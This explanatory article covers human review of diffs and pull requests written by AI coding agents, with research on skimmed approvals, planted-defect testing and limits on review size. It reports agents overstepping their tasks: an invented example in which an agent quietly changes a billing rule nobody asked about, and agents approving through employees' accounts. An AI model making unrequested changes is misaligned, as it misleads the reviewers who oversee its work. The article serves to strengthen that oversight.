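# Diff-based review of changes that AI agents propose to code, documents and data

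## What a diff shows and what its reviewer decides

A diff shows the differences between two versions of a file or set of files. Programmers have used diffs since the 1970s to check and exchange changes to code. Lawyers use similar displays to compare drafts of a contract, and analysts use them to compare two versions of a table. The reader of a diff usually has to decide whether the new version should replace the old one.

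People now face that decision far more often, because AI agents (programs that use a language model to carry out a task over many steps) write changes too. GitHub, the largest site for hosting code, reported that agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month in June 2026. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) cites this figure as a sign of the strain on existing ways of working. A pull request is a proposed set of changes to a code repository, which holds a project's files and their history. It stays open to review until someone merges it, which makes the changes part of the project, or closes it. The reviewer, who makes that decision, mostly looks at a diff.

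### The parts of a diff

Suppose someone asks an agent to tidy a billing program by giving the 30-day grace period a name, in place of a bare number in the code. The agent returns this (invented) change:

```diff
--- a/fees.py
+++ b/fees.py
@@ -14,7 +14,8 @@ def late_fee(days, balance):
     if balance <= 0:
         return 0
     rate = 0.05
-    if days > 30:
+    grace_days = 30
+    if days >= grace_days:
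         fee = balance * rate
         return round(fee, 2)
     return 0
```

The first two lines are the file header, which names the old version after the minus signs and the new version after the plus signs. The line with the double at signs opens a hunk, one contiguous block of changed lines together with a few unchanged lines around it. According to the numbers on that line, the hunk covers seven lines of the old file and eight lines of the new one, starting at line 14 in both. The text at the end of the line is there only to show which function the hunk is in. A longer diff has one header per file and one hunk for each separate place where the file changed.

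Inside the hunk, a minus sign marks a line that exists only in the old version, and a plus sign marks a line that exists only in the new one. The format has no sign for an altered line, so an edit appears as a removal next to an addition. Lines that begin with a space are context lines, which are the same in both versions. The usual default is three above and three below the change. Context lines help the reader find where the change belongs. According to the GNU manual for diff, the companion program patch can also search for them to apply a change correctly even when the target file has since shifted by a few lines.

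The example uses the unified layout, in which old and new lines share one column. A side-by-side layout puts the old file on the left and the new file on the right, with matching lines aligned. The old line 17 would appear across from the two lines that replace it. This layout takes twice the width, but a reader can read each version straight through without skipping over lines from the other.

The diff also contains a mistake. It changes `>` to `>=`, which nobody asked for, so a fee that used to apply after more than 30 days now applies from day 30. A customer who pays on day 30 therefore owes five percent. The usual diff program compares lines only as text, so it marks the harmless new name and the changed rule with the same plus sign.

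Douglas McIlroy wrote the original diff program at Bell Labs in the early 1970s, after a prototype by James Hunt, and it came out with the fifth edition of Unix in 1974. Its early output listed instructions for turning one file into the other, without showing the unchanged lines around each change. Programmers at Berkeley added these context lines in 1981. In 1984, Larry Wall's patch program made it practical to mail a change to a stranger, who could read it and then apply it. Wayne Davison devised the unified format in 1990, and it remains the most common format for exchanging code changes.

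### From a request to a merge

A person starts an agent change by typing a task into an editor or a chat window, or by assigning the agent an issue from a project's list of open issues. The agent reads the files that seem relevant, edits some of them, often runs the project's tests, and revises. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) note in *Plausible Is Not Enough* that tools such as Claude Code, Codex Web and Copilot's cloud agent can also create a branch (a separate line of work within the repository) and open the pull request, with varying amounts of human direction.

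A person may see the change at several points. In an editor, each edit can appear as a small diff that the user keeps or undoes. The user can also review the edits at the commit, when the user or the agent saves a set of them as one entry in the project's history. The pull request then combines all the commits into one diff. It usually comes with a change summary, which is a plain-language explanation of what the change does and why, along with test results and perhaps comments from an AI reviewer. Outside software, the equivalent is a document with tracked changes, where the reader accepts or rejects insertions and deletions without test results. A change can pass all of these points without anyone reading it, unless the project requires approval.

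Code review follows fairly standard steps, which *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (Davila and Nunes, 2021) describes from 139 papers. An author prepares the changed code and a description, suitable reviewers are invited, and each of them checks the code and discusses it with the author. The change is then accepted, rejected or sent back for rework, which starts another cycle. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) reports that authors at Google also look at their own diff before they send it to anyone. When an agent writes the change, the person who set the task has to do this first check, which is easy to skip.

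Approval can also come from an agent rather than a person. *Who Approved This?* (2026), a study of coding agents at a financial technology startup, highlights the gap between who makes a change and who decides on it. At the AI company Anthropic, review agents comment on nearly all internal pull requests but do not approve them, whereas GitHub's review agent can give approval. Some review is also moving out of pull requests. Zed, which makes a code editor, has built Delta, a tool that lets developers question the agent, comment on its code and integrate the result in one conversation. Treude and Baltes found 33 people and 570 changes on Delta's own repository by mid-September 2026. They found no other replacement for pull requests that anyone reported using.

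### Four possible outcomes

Reviewing a change is a detection task in every setting. The change either has a defect or does not, and the reviewer either objects or approves.

| | Reviewer objects | Reviewer approves |
|---|---|---|
| Change has a defect | Defect caught | Defect missed |
| Change is sound | False alarm | Correct approval |

The detection rate is the share of the defects present that the reviewer finds:

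detection rate = defects caught / (defects caught + defects missed)

Suppose an agent proposes 100 changes, 20 of which contain one defect each. A reviewer who catches 12 of the defects and objects to 4 of the 80 sound changes has a detection rate of 60 percent (12/20) and a false alarm rate of 5 percent (4/80). Of the 84 changes that the reviewer approves, 8 are defective. The share of correct decisions is a poor measure of review, because someone who approved everything unread would be right 80 times out of 100 without detecting a single defect. If the agent produced five times as many changes of the same quality, 40 defects would get through even if the reviewer kept up the same detection rate.

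In *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (1976), Fagan called the share of errors that inspections find "error detection efficiency" and used it to estimate how many errors remained. For example, if inspections catch half of all errors and one inspection has found 10, about 10 remain. For a program at the insurer Aetna, inspections of the design and the code found 38 errors per thousand statements. Unit testing found 8 more, and later testing and six months of use found none, so inspections had found 38 out of 46, or 82 percent. The 46 includes only errors that were eventually found, so any that stayed hidden would make the true rate lower.

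Experimenters plant defects so that they know how many there are to find. In *First Come First Served* (2022), 52 of 106 participants found one planted defect and 50 found the other. Such a rate is harder to get from repository records. *Which bugs are missed in code reviews* (2022) identified 187 missed bugs from 173 pull requests, but judging how good the reviewers were would also require a matching count of the bugs they caught.

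False alarms are harder to measure than the table suggests. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) scores AI reviewers on 265 changes that each contain a known security flaw, and warns that a finding which matches no known flaw may still be correct, since the reference list is incomplete. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), AI reviewers rejected correct patches 27 times, and in 24 of those cases the objection named a real defect, usually one that the project's official fix also had. In the same experiment, one model, Haiku, accepted 28 wrong patches at its high effort setting, though 16 of those reviews had named the defect. Any detection figure therefore depends on whether the researchers counted the defects that reviewers named or the patches they rejected.

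A reviewer can also trade one kind of error for the other. Rahman and colleagues asked 239 practitioners the same questions about human and AI authors. When some uncertainty remained, 19.4 percent said they would block a human-authored pull request, while 43.9 percent said they would block an AI-authored one. If people act as they answered, greater caution should let fewer defects through, but it will also hold up more sound changes because it does not make reviewers better at telling the two apart.

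### From inspection meetings to light review

Fagan's figures came from a process that few programmers today would recognize. An inspection team had about four members: a trained moderator, the designer, the coder and a tester. After an overview and individual preparation, they met in a room, where a reader, usually the coder, paraphrased the design while the others looked for errors. They did not look for solutions during the meeting. Fagan advised stopping after two hours because teams became less effective at finding errors. Rework followed, and the moderator checked every fix.

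Fagan believed that the meeting found far more errors than the preparation did, but later studies contradicted him. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) traces the shift away from meetings to work in the 1990s by Votta, who found that reviewers caught most defects while preparing alone. It also cites a comparison by Johnson and Tjahjono, in which reviews with and without meetings found defects at similar rates. Open-source contributors, who could not meet anyway, were already mailing patches to a list and discussing them by email. Web tools came next, including Google's Mondrian in 2006, and GitHub popularized the pull request after its launch in 2008. By the time Sadowski and colleagues examined nine million changes at Google, the median change was 24 lines long, one reviewer was normal, and the median review took under four hours from start to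 finish.

Light review also has purposes other than finding defects. In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird surveyed 873 programmers at Microsoft, and 44 percent gave finding defects as their first reason for reviewing. But in a sample of 570 review comments, only 14 percent concerned defects, mostly small logic errors, while 29 percent proposed improvements such as more readable code. Programmers also valued review for spreading knowledge, so that more than one person understands each part of the system. Google introduced review mainly to make people write code that others could understand.

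*The End of Code Review* (2026) uses this record to argue that coding agents can take over inspection from people, who were never very good at catching deep errors. The record gives some support for this, but the share of comments about defects is not a detection rate, and it would be low in a team whose code had few defects. It is also unclear how anyone would come to know the code if agents did the inspection.

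### What changes when the author is an agent

Bacchelli and Bird found that reviewers struggled most to understand why a change had been made, and often went to ask the author in person. When an agent wrote the change, there can be nobody to ask. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers and surveyed 2,590 at a large software company. Of those who could compare, 49 percent said authors were now unable to explain or justify a change more often, and 26 percent said less often. In Rahman and colleagues' survey, 29.3 percent of respondents gave unclear ownership as a reason to pause the review of an AI-authored change, twice the share for human-authored changes.

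Changes are also larger. Sixty percent of Newman and colleagues' respondents said they saw oversized changes more often than before, while 13 percent said they saw them less often. The effort of writing code by hand used to limit how much anyone could submit. The maintainers of Ghostty, a terminal program, cited the loss of that "natural effort-based backpressure" as a reason for restricting who may open pull requests.

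Agents tend to produce tidy code with a fluent description whether or not the logic is sound. Among Newman and colleagues' respondents, 47 percent said that descriptions lacking the needed context had become rarer, while 20 percent said they had become more common. But 40 percent saw more subtly incorrect code, and only 26 percent saw less. One interviewee recalled an agent's fix that solved the reported problem but broke the way nearly everyone viewed their mail, which the team noticed only after merging it. Reviewers used to check a trusted colleague's work less closely than a newcomer's, but another interviewee now reviews every pull request as if an intern had written it.

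The teaching side of review also suffers. 62 percent of respondents agreed that their exchanges with authors feel less like mentoring, and 19 percent disagreed. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 54 respondents likewise described moving from mentoring toward brisk, checklist-like exchanges.

These are all self-reports of what people notice, and people may not review the way they say they do. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a code revision. Labeling the revision as AI-written had no clear effect on their decisions, but more complex code led them to accept more wrong revisions.

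Because the author is not there to explain the change, several companies now propose giving reviewers a record of the agent's session, including its prompts and actions. Treude and Baltes found 22 documents that described the loss of such information as a problem, and none that tested whether having it helps a reviewer find defects. They plan an experiment comparing the diff alone with the diff plus the prompt, a short rationale or the full session record.

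## Finding out whether agent changes are read before approval

A code repository records who approved a change, when they approved it and what comments they left, but not whether anyone read the diff. Researchers therefore have to infer this from comments and timestamps or ask reviewers, and these methods have produced conflicting answers.

### Comments in public repositories

Much of the research uses AIDev, a collection of more than 932,000 GitHub pull requests that Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025) presented in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*. For *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) studied the 33,596 agent pull requests in AIDev that came from repositories with at least 100 GitHub stars, a rough sign of popularity. They found no recorded review on 61 percent and comments from only AI reviewers on another 23 percent.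 A person had left some trace on the remaining 16 percent.

These figures look like approval without reading on a large scale, but there is no human baseline in them. For that, Duma and colleagues turned to the repositories where AIDev has changes by both kinds of author:

| | Agent changes | Human changes |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| Any recorded review | 71% | 65% |
| Any recorded human part in the review | 30% | 31% |
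| Humans alone, as a share of reviewed changes | 8% | 25% |
| Humans and AI together, as a share of reviewed changes | 34% | 22% |
| AI alone, as a share of reviewed changes | 58% | 53% |

Here agent changes received a review slightly more often than human ones, and people took part about equally often. The main difference is that people rarely reviewed an agent's change without an AI reviewer also commenting. About 26 percent of human comments on agent changes were instructions to an agent, for example to fix a failed style check, compared with 2 percent on human changes. These instructions don't show whether the person read the change carefully or only glanced at a failed check.

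The 61 percent comes mostly from the other repositories. Subtracting one set of counts from the other shows that 74 percent of agent changes there had no recorded review, compared with 29 percent in the repositories with both kinds of author. A project run by one person may have no review comments on any change, whoever wrote it, so the higher figure may have little to do with agents.

### Why a missing comment does not prove a missing reading

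Duma and colleagues counted every pull request without comments as unreviewed, but warn that some may have had a silent approval. A reviewer who reads a change closely and finds nothing wrong has little reason to comment. The person who set the agent's task may also have read each edit in an editor before the pull request existed. In both cases, the repository looks the same as if nobody had read the change.

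A comment is also weak evidence that someone did read the change. Duma and colleagues count thanks, reminders and "lgtm" (looks good to me) as human review, because they could not reliably separate them from real criticism. Some comments that people post are also written by AI. Of 996 developers whom Newman and colleagues asked about using AI in reviewing, 23 percent had AI-generated comments posted automatically without editing them, and 13 percent posted them unchanged by hand. If these comments appear under the developer's own account, a researcher will count them as human review.

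Approvals have the same problem. At the startup in *Who Approved This?*, agents acted through employees' accounts, so a person's name on an approval did not show that a person had made the decision. Approvals in this private repository still served as evidence of compliance.

### What reviewers comment on

Once a person starts to discuss an agent's change, the discussion tends to run a little longer than one about human-written code. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, collected 278,790 conversations attached to particular hunks in 300 open-source projects, from 2022 to November 2025. Human reviewers exchanged 11.8 percent more rounds of comments on the agent-generated code.

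This result covers only the hunks that someone commented on, so it cannot show how many went unread. Only 6,519 conversations, 2.3 percent of the total, began with a person commenting on an agent's code. The researchers also identified the author from the account that opened the pull request, so code that an agent wrote and a person submitted counted as human-written, which probably blurs the comparison.

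More than 95 percent of comments from AI reviewers proposed an improvement to the code or pointed out a defect. Human reviewers did this too, but they also asked why a change was made, discussed tests and explained how things worked. Projects adopted 56.5 percent of the code suggestions from people and 16.6 percent of those from AI reviewers. Of the conversations that an AI reviewer began, 85 to 87 percent ended after its first comment. A pull request can therefore collect many review comments with little discussion.

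AI reviewers seem to speed up decisions. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (2026), which covers 1.02 million reviewed pull requests in 207 projects, found faster decisions in reviews that AI agents started or that involved several agents. It found no matching gain in review quality. Projects chose when to bring in AI reviewers, so other changes in the same projects could account for part of the difference in speed.

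### What reviewers say about their own reading

Newman and colleagues' survey from July and August 2026 gives the most direct evidence of skimming. In it, 35 percent of respondents said that at least half the time they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to. Of those who could compare with the time before AI-assisted authoring, 47 percent said this now happened more often and 19 percent said less often. Also, 42 percent said pressure to review faster had grown, and 13 percent said it had eased. One interviewee said that "lots of people just rubber stamp PRs", and another said that authors in a rush "want an approval, they don't want a review".

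Fatigue partly explains the lighter reading. Of the respondents, 56 percent agreed that review drained them more than before, while 24 percent disagreed, and a little over half said they had less patience and focus for it. One interviewee, who had been expected to stay in full control of the agent's work, described suddenly losing the patience to read line by line. But some lighter reading is deliberate. Seventy-one percent said their reviewing had moved toward design and intent, and some interviewees who trusted AI to catch small errors were comfortable with that.

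Respondents who used or saw more AI review did not report less difficulty keeping up with their review workload on any of the four measures the researchers tested. People who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty, perhaps because those with the longest queues turned to it first. Yet 78 percent of respondents thought AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and 68 percent thought it had made them faster. Reviews could have become faster without easing the workload if the number of changes grew enough to offset the time saved on each one. The response rate was about 9 percent, so people with strong feelings about review may be overrepresented.

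Respondents to Rahman and colleagues' survey said they were stricter with agents. Sixty-five percent gave AI-authored pull requests less initial trust than human-authored ones, and 61 percent said they required more evidence before approving them. More respondents would accept their own reasoning through critical cases as sufficient evidence for an AI-authored change (55 percent) than for a human-authored one (28.5 percent), and fewer would accept test coverage. They also gave more priority to running AI-authored code themselves and inspecting the tests, and more of them would rewrite part of the logic to check it.

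### Evidence from inside companies

Public repositories are weak evidence about companies, where reviewers are paid to review and often have to. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) used records from Jellyfish, whose software tracks engineering teams' work. They compared how firms changed after adopting AI tools with how firms that adopted them later or not at all changed over the same period. In the August 2026 version, which covers 718 firms, coding agents raised the number of pull requests by 23 percent and lines of code by 30 percent. The number of resolved issues, used to measure completed work, showed no statistically significant rise, and the data ruled out a rise above 12 percent. Chen and Stratton attribute the gap to code review, which took longer and involved more comments, with a larger share of changes sent back for revision.

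They revised the paper in November, with data on 655 firms. Woodruff (2026) reports in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* that, in the new version, time from submission to approval rose by 56 percent and comments per change by 39 percent. Pull requests rose by 36 percent and lines of code by 44 percent, so the average change grew only slightly, and its length can explain little of the delay. Developers' reported bugs did not change significantly. Woodruff, a software developer, had written days earlier that most teams respond to the increase in code by rubber-stamping it, but withdrew the claim after reading the paper.

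The longer average time may be weak evidence that reviewers read agent changes. The average covers all changes at a firm, so reviewers could be studying some agent changes closely while approving others unread. Much of the added time is waiting, since Woodruff also reports that changes waited 60 percent longer for a reviewer to pick them up. And Woodruff points out that firms that pay to measure their engineering may review more carefully than others.

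Averages can also hide companies where the trend was the opposite. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized company that set out in mid-2025 to double its merged pull requests per engineer. According to Newman and colleagues' summary, the review load rose in step with output, and AI review largely replaced human review.

### Why studies of the same data disagree

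Researchers using AIDev have reached opposite conclusions about who dominates the reviewing. Li and colleagues described human reviewers as dominant for three agents, with people alone reviewing 33.2 percent of Devin's pull requests, 32.6 percent of Cursor's and 23.8 percent of Claude Code's. Duma and colleagues described AI reviewers as dominant, and found that people alone reviewed 10 percent of the agent changes that received any review.

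One likely reason is that Duma and colleagues pooled all the agents. The original AIDev paper found that pull requests by OpenAI's Codex went through review about ten times faster than human ones, but left open whether anyone had examined them in depth. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that Codex changes drew significantly fewer comments than those of the other agents, while changes by four of the five agents drew more comments than human ones. Codex may get easier tasks, but whatever the reason, a pooled figure depends heavily on how many of the changes are from Codex.

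Some labels in AIDev are also wrong. Duma and colleagues removed 1,044 pull requests from the human-authored sample because automated accounts or AI agents had written them. Agent code that carries no label stays in the human group and makes the two groups look more alike. Duma and colleagues also removed 588 comments on agent changes that came from automated accounts posing as ordinary users. These were about 5 percent of the comments first counted as human, too few to explain the difference from Li and colleagues' results. The comparison did not adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes, and it did not measure the quality of the reviews.

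Results from other datasets depend just as much on how researchers count. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter in open-source AI projects. Changes with detectable AI use were typically reviewed less often than the rest, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor, so that people who submit many changes no longer dominated. Accounts that submitted very large numbers of changes had review rates below 30 percent, whether or not they showed signs of AI use. The gap may therefore reflect a few prolific accounts more than any general leniency toward AI.

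Another choice is whether to count the person who set the agent's task as a reviewer or as an author. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, used a separate collection of public pull requests and found that this choice determines whether agent changes get more or less independent review than human ones. The developer who invoked the agent was the only person to examine 40.1 percent of agent changes, while 21.5 percent of human changes had no reviewer other than their author. Counting the developer as an author seems better for measuring how well review finds defects, because someone who has just steered an agent to a solution is poorly placed to question it, even though they may have read every line.

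The answer also depends on when the changes were made. Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of merged agent changes without any human review fell from over 50 percent in mid-2025 to near the human level of about 14 percent by early 2026. They contrast this with Yu and colleagues' finding that individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time. Both trends can occur if projects start to require a review while each reviewer puts less effort into it.

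### Why stated and recorded conduct differ

The strictness that Rahman and colleagues found is hard to reconcile with the many agent changes that have no human comments. Part of the difference is that the survey reached practitioners willing to answer questions about review, while AIDev covers whatever happened in popular public projects, including those with a single maintainer.

The survey questions also concern a change the respondent is already reviewing, and reviewers can't block a change over remaining uncertainty unless they have read enough of it to be uncertain. They could truthfully say they are stricter with agents and still read a smaller share of what agents submit. This explanation fits the longer discussions that Zhong and colleagues found, the extra comments and revisions in Chen and Stratton's firms, and the shortage of time and patience in Newman and colleagues' survey.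 It remains a plausible guess because none of the studies compared the same people's stated standards with how much they actually read.

Some evidence suggests that reviewers do check AI-written code more strictly, as they say they do. Rahman and colleagues cite a laboratory study by Tang and colleagues in which 28 students validated and repaired code. Telling the students that the code came from a language model increased some kinds of checking and improved their results. But the AI label had no clear effect in a larger experiment by Singh and colleagues. Published averages are therefore a poor guide to how any particular team reviews changes, and a team that wants to know whether its reviewers read agent changes before approving them has to measure its own reviewing.

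### Measuring time and files opened

A team can start with the timestamps it already has:

time per changed line = time between the review request and approval / lines added and removed

The repository does not show how much of the time between request and approval the reviewer spent reading, so this interval is only an upper limit on reading time. Suppose a reviewer approves a 600-line agent change 90 seconds after the request. That allows 0.15 seconds per line, which is too little time to read them. A change of the same size that waited two days may have had an hour of attention or none. The measure can therefore identify some changes that were approved without being read, but it cannot show that the others were reviewed carefully.

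To set a threshold, a few reviewers can time themselves reading typical changes at a pace they consider adequate. The team then counts the approvals that were far faster than that pace. The line count should exclude lock files and other generated files, which nobody is expected to read. Before drawing conclusions, it helps to ask reviewers about a sample of the fast approvals, because a reviewer may have read the change earlier, in an editor or in a conversation with the agent.

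The share of changed files that the reviewer opened gives more detail. GitHub lets reviewers mark each file in a pull request as viewed, which is enough for a trial if everyone agrees to use the marks honestly. Otherwise, the team needs a review tool or browser extension that logs which files someone displayed and for how long. Someone may still open a file without reading it. Eye tracking can give better evidence of reading, but it is practical only in a laboratory.

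This kind of logging is employee monitoring, so the team should agree to it first and see only combined results. If managers set individual targets for time per line, reviewers can meet them by leaving a tab open.

### Planting known defects

Time and file counts cannot show whether a reviewer understood the code. For that, the team needs changes whose defects it already knows. Someone who will not review the changes, here called the coordinator, can run the test over several weeks:

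1. Ask the reviewers for consent. They should know the period of the test and the kinds of defects, but not which changes will contain them.
2. Write defects modeled on bugs that previously reached users. Discard any that the automated tests catch, because a reviewer would normally never have to find those.
3. Put one defect in each of a random selection of agent changes, before they go to review. Leave other changes as they are.
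4. Write down in advance where each defect is and what a reviewer must say to be credited with finding it. Rejecting the change for another reason does not count.
5. Block these changes from merging until the coordinator has removed the defect, and tell the reviewer about it as soon as they decide.

Consent matters partly because reviewers who are tested without it may stop cooperating. In 2021 the Linux kernel maintainers stopped accepting contributions from the University of Minnesota after researchers there submitted deliberately flawed patches without telling them.

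The coordinator can use the untouched changes to estimate how often reviewers raise false alarms, though some objections to those changes may be correct. If the team also plants defects in human-written changes of similar size and difficulty, it can check whether reviewers are stricter with agents.

Suppose reviewers catch 9 of 20 planted defects. The detection rate is 45 percent, but another 20 defects would probably have given a different result. A 95 percent confidence interval shows how much uncertainty a sample of this size leaves. The Wilson method suits small samples. With p for the observed rate, n for the number of defects and z = 1.96 for 95 percent confidence, the interval runs from the center minus the margin to the center plus the margin:

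center = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

margin = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n)

For p = 0.45 and n = 20, the center is 0.458 and the margin 0.200, so the interval is about 26 to 66 percent. The team now knows that its reviewers miss a substantial share of such defects, but that share could plausibly be anywhere from a third to nearly three quarters. If reviewers caught 36 of 80, the rate would be the same, but the interval would narrow to about 35 to 56 percent.

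Small tests are therefore better at exposing serious problems than at tracking improvement. If reviewers catch only 2 of 20 planted defects, the interval for their catch rate is about 3 to 30 percent, and even 30 percent is poor. But if a team goes from 9 of 20 to 12 of 20 after changing its process, the difference could easily be due to chance. To have an 80 percent chance of confirming a true rise from 45 to 60 percent, the team would need about 170 defects before the change and 170 after it. Few teams can plant that many without wearing out their reviewers.

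The uncertainty is wider than the formula gives when a few people do most of the reviewing, because one careless reviewer can account for many of the misses. The measured catch rate is also probably too high, since people tend to read more closely when they know they are being tested. Spreading a few planted defects over a long period reduces this effect.

The coordinator can then compare the misses with the record of files opened. If, for example, 7 of the 11 missed defects were in files the reviewer never opened, reviewers need smaller changes, more time or better guidance on where to look. If reviewers opened nearly all the files, more reading time alone may not help, and the team should check whether the diff and its description gave them enough information to recognize the defects.

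## Setting a limit on the size of one review

A reviewer may leave files unopened because there is too much to read in the time available, and agents are adding to the amount. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the significant lines of code in each change merged by a person rose by 105.9 percent in a year. Changes per developer rose by 51 percent, and the researchers attribute more than 80 percent of that rise to agents. If both figures apply to the same changes, each developer now submits about three times as many lines as a year earlier (2.06 × 1.51 ≈ 3.1). Meanwhile, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

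Changes have grown more at some companies than at others. DX, which sells software for measuring engineering work, found that the median pull request had grown by 64 percent, according to *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) in the company's newsletter. In the firms Chen and Stratton studied, the average change grew only slightly.

Many teams try to cap the size of a change, often at 200 or 400 lines. There is good evidence for keeping reviews small, but only weak evidence for any particular number.

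### Why larger changes are harder to check

A reviewer has to keep part of a change in mind while reading the rest, and working memory holds only a few items at once. Experience helps, because a programmer who recognizes a familiar pattern can remember it as one item.

Some defects are visible only when the reviewer compares two places in the code. Suppose a function expects an old position and then a new one, but a call in another file passes them in the opposite order. The function and the call each look fine alone. Researchers call this a delocalized defect. The number of pairs to compare grows much faster than the change does, from 3 pairs for 3 changed parts to 210 pairs for 21. Most pairs contain unrelated parts, but the reviewer doesn't know in advance which pairs matter.

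Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli tested these ideas in 2017 and reported the results in *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*. Fifty developers, nearly all professionals, each reviewed three changes to a text editor in a side-by-side diff. The changes already contained a few defects, and the researchers added more. The reading speeds below are the number of lines shown divided by the mean review time.

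| | Small change | Large change B | Large change A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines shown | 31 | 233 | 490 |
| Changed parts | 3 | 21 | 15 |
| Known defects | 3 | 10 | 9 |
| Mean share of defects found | 59% | 35% | 35% |
| Mean review time | 8 min | 27 min | 24 min |
| Lines per hour | about 220 | about 520 | about 1,230 |

Reviewers did much worse on the two large changes than on the small one, but no worse at 490 lines than at 233. One likely reason is that the 490-line change contained a lot of moved code, while the 233-line one had more complicated logic. The three changes also had different defects, so the researchers compared how often reviewers found swapped arguments in a function call, a defect that occurred in both the small change and the 490-line one. Reviewers found the swap in the small change 76 percent of the time. Those who saw the 490-line change as their first large review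 found its two swaps 36 and 32 percent of the time.

Working memory explains only part of this. Among the 45 participants who took a memory test, those with higher scores tended to find more delocalized defects, but the correlation was modest (0.24 on a scale from −1 to 1), and for other defects it was practically zero. The drop on large changes was not significantly bigger for people with lower scores, although it should have been if overloaded memory had caused it. Participants may all have tried less hard on those changes. Review time was the strongest predictor of the number of defects found, with about one more defect for every extra 15 minutes.

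The evidence on tiredness is also mixed. Participants spent 30 minutes on their first large review and 21 on their second, and found fewer defects in the second. Another 37 people gave up during one of the large reviews. But how tired people said they were at the start did not predict how many defects they found, and the swapped arguments were about as hard to find in the second large review as in the first.

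The experiment has some weaknesses as a guide to daily work. Reviewers always saw the small change first, they didn't know the code, and the changes had far more defects per line than usual. Still, because it used known defects and real changes, it is better evidence on size than the older studies that teams base their limits on.

### Where the usual numbers come from

The figure of 200 lines an hour comes from the Personal Software Process, a training method in which programmers record their own time and defects. *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009) analyzed two sets of data from it, covering 371 and 246 programs. Reviewers who kept to the recommended 200 lines an hour or less found more than half of the defects in code. Reading speed still mattered after the analysis accounted for differences in developers' ability.

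However, these programmers were reviewing their own work, so they already knew what the code was for. A reviewer of an agent's change often has to work that out, and may need a slower pace. The study also tested a speed that the method already recommended, so it does not show that 200 is the best one. Teams may also exceed the recommended speed. Paulk (2005), in *An Empirical Study of Process Discipline and Software Quality*, found that this may happen even where people review consistently.

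The limit of 200 to 400 lines per review comes from a study at Cisco by Smart Bear, which sold the review tool Cisco used. Over ten months ending in May 2006, the tool recorded 2,500 reviews by 50 developers. Smart Bear's summary, *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, published by AgileConnection, recommends reviewing no more than 200 lines at once, or 400 at most, reading no faster than 400 to 500 lines an hour, and stopping after 60 to 90 minutes. The statistical methods are in a separate book.

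The main weakness is that nobody knew how many defects the changes contained. Smart Bear used the number found per thousand lines as its measure of effective review, but that number depends on two things:

defects found per line = defects present per line × detection rate

If large changes contain more routine code, they may have fewer defects per line. Reviewers would then find fewer defects per line even if they were just as good at spotting them.

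The number of defects found per thousand lines will also be lower in larger changes if reviewers spend about the same time on every change. The summary gives 15 defects an hour as a typical rate. At that rate, a reviewer who stops after an hour will have found 75 defects per thousand lines in a 200-line change, but only 15 per thousand in a 1,000-line change. This is a good reason to allow more time for larger changes, but it does not show that people's ability to review drops at 200 lines.

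The summary also suggests that anyone reading more than 1,000 lines an hour is probably not looking at the code. Baum and colleagues' participants went through the 490-line change faster than that on average and still found a third of its defects. A speed limit that suits new logic can be too strict for moved code, which is quick to read.

### Complexity matters more than the AI label

Line counts are convenient, but they miss much of what makes code hard to review. In the experiment by Singh and colleagues mentioned earlier, *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), complex code led people to accept more wrong revisions, but an AI label did not. Each revision was new code offered in response to a reviewer's comment, a kind of change that people on GitHub can accept with one click.

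The researchers suspected that people under a heavier mental load would rely on whatever suggestion was available, and the result is consistent with this. The effect of complexity did not clearly depend on the label. The experiment varied complexity rather than length, so it cannot be used to set a limit in lines, but it does suggest setting a lower limit for complicated code.

In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (2026), participants rated four pieces of code with randomly assigned labels stating the author's rank and whether the author had used AI. Rank biased the ratings, but disclosure of AI use did not.

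These experiments give little reason to set a stricter limit just for changes labeled as AI-written. The practitioners Rahman and colleagues surveyed put more weight on limited size when deciding whether to trust an AI-authored pull request. But a limit that applies to everyone would also address that concern, without giving anyone a reason to hide an agent's part in a change.

### AI reviewers also miss more in large changes

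AI reviewers also do worse as changes grow, even though they don't get tired. For *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) collected bugs that people had found in 98 open-source repositories, during review or after merging. They traced each bug to the pull request that introduced it, gave an agent the repository as it stood at that time, and checked whether its review identified the bug. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, identified 71.9 percent of the bugs in its first five comments. Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, identified 47.7 percent.

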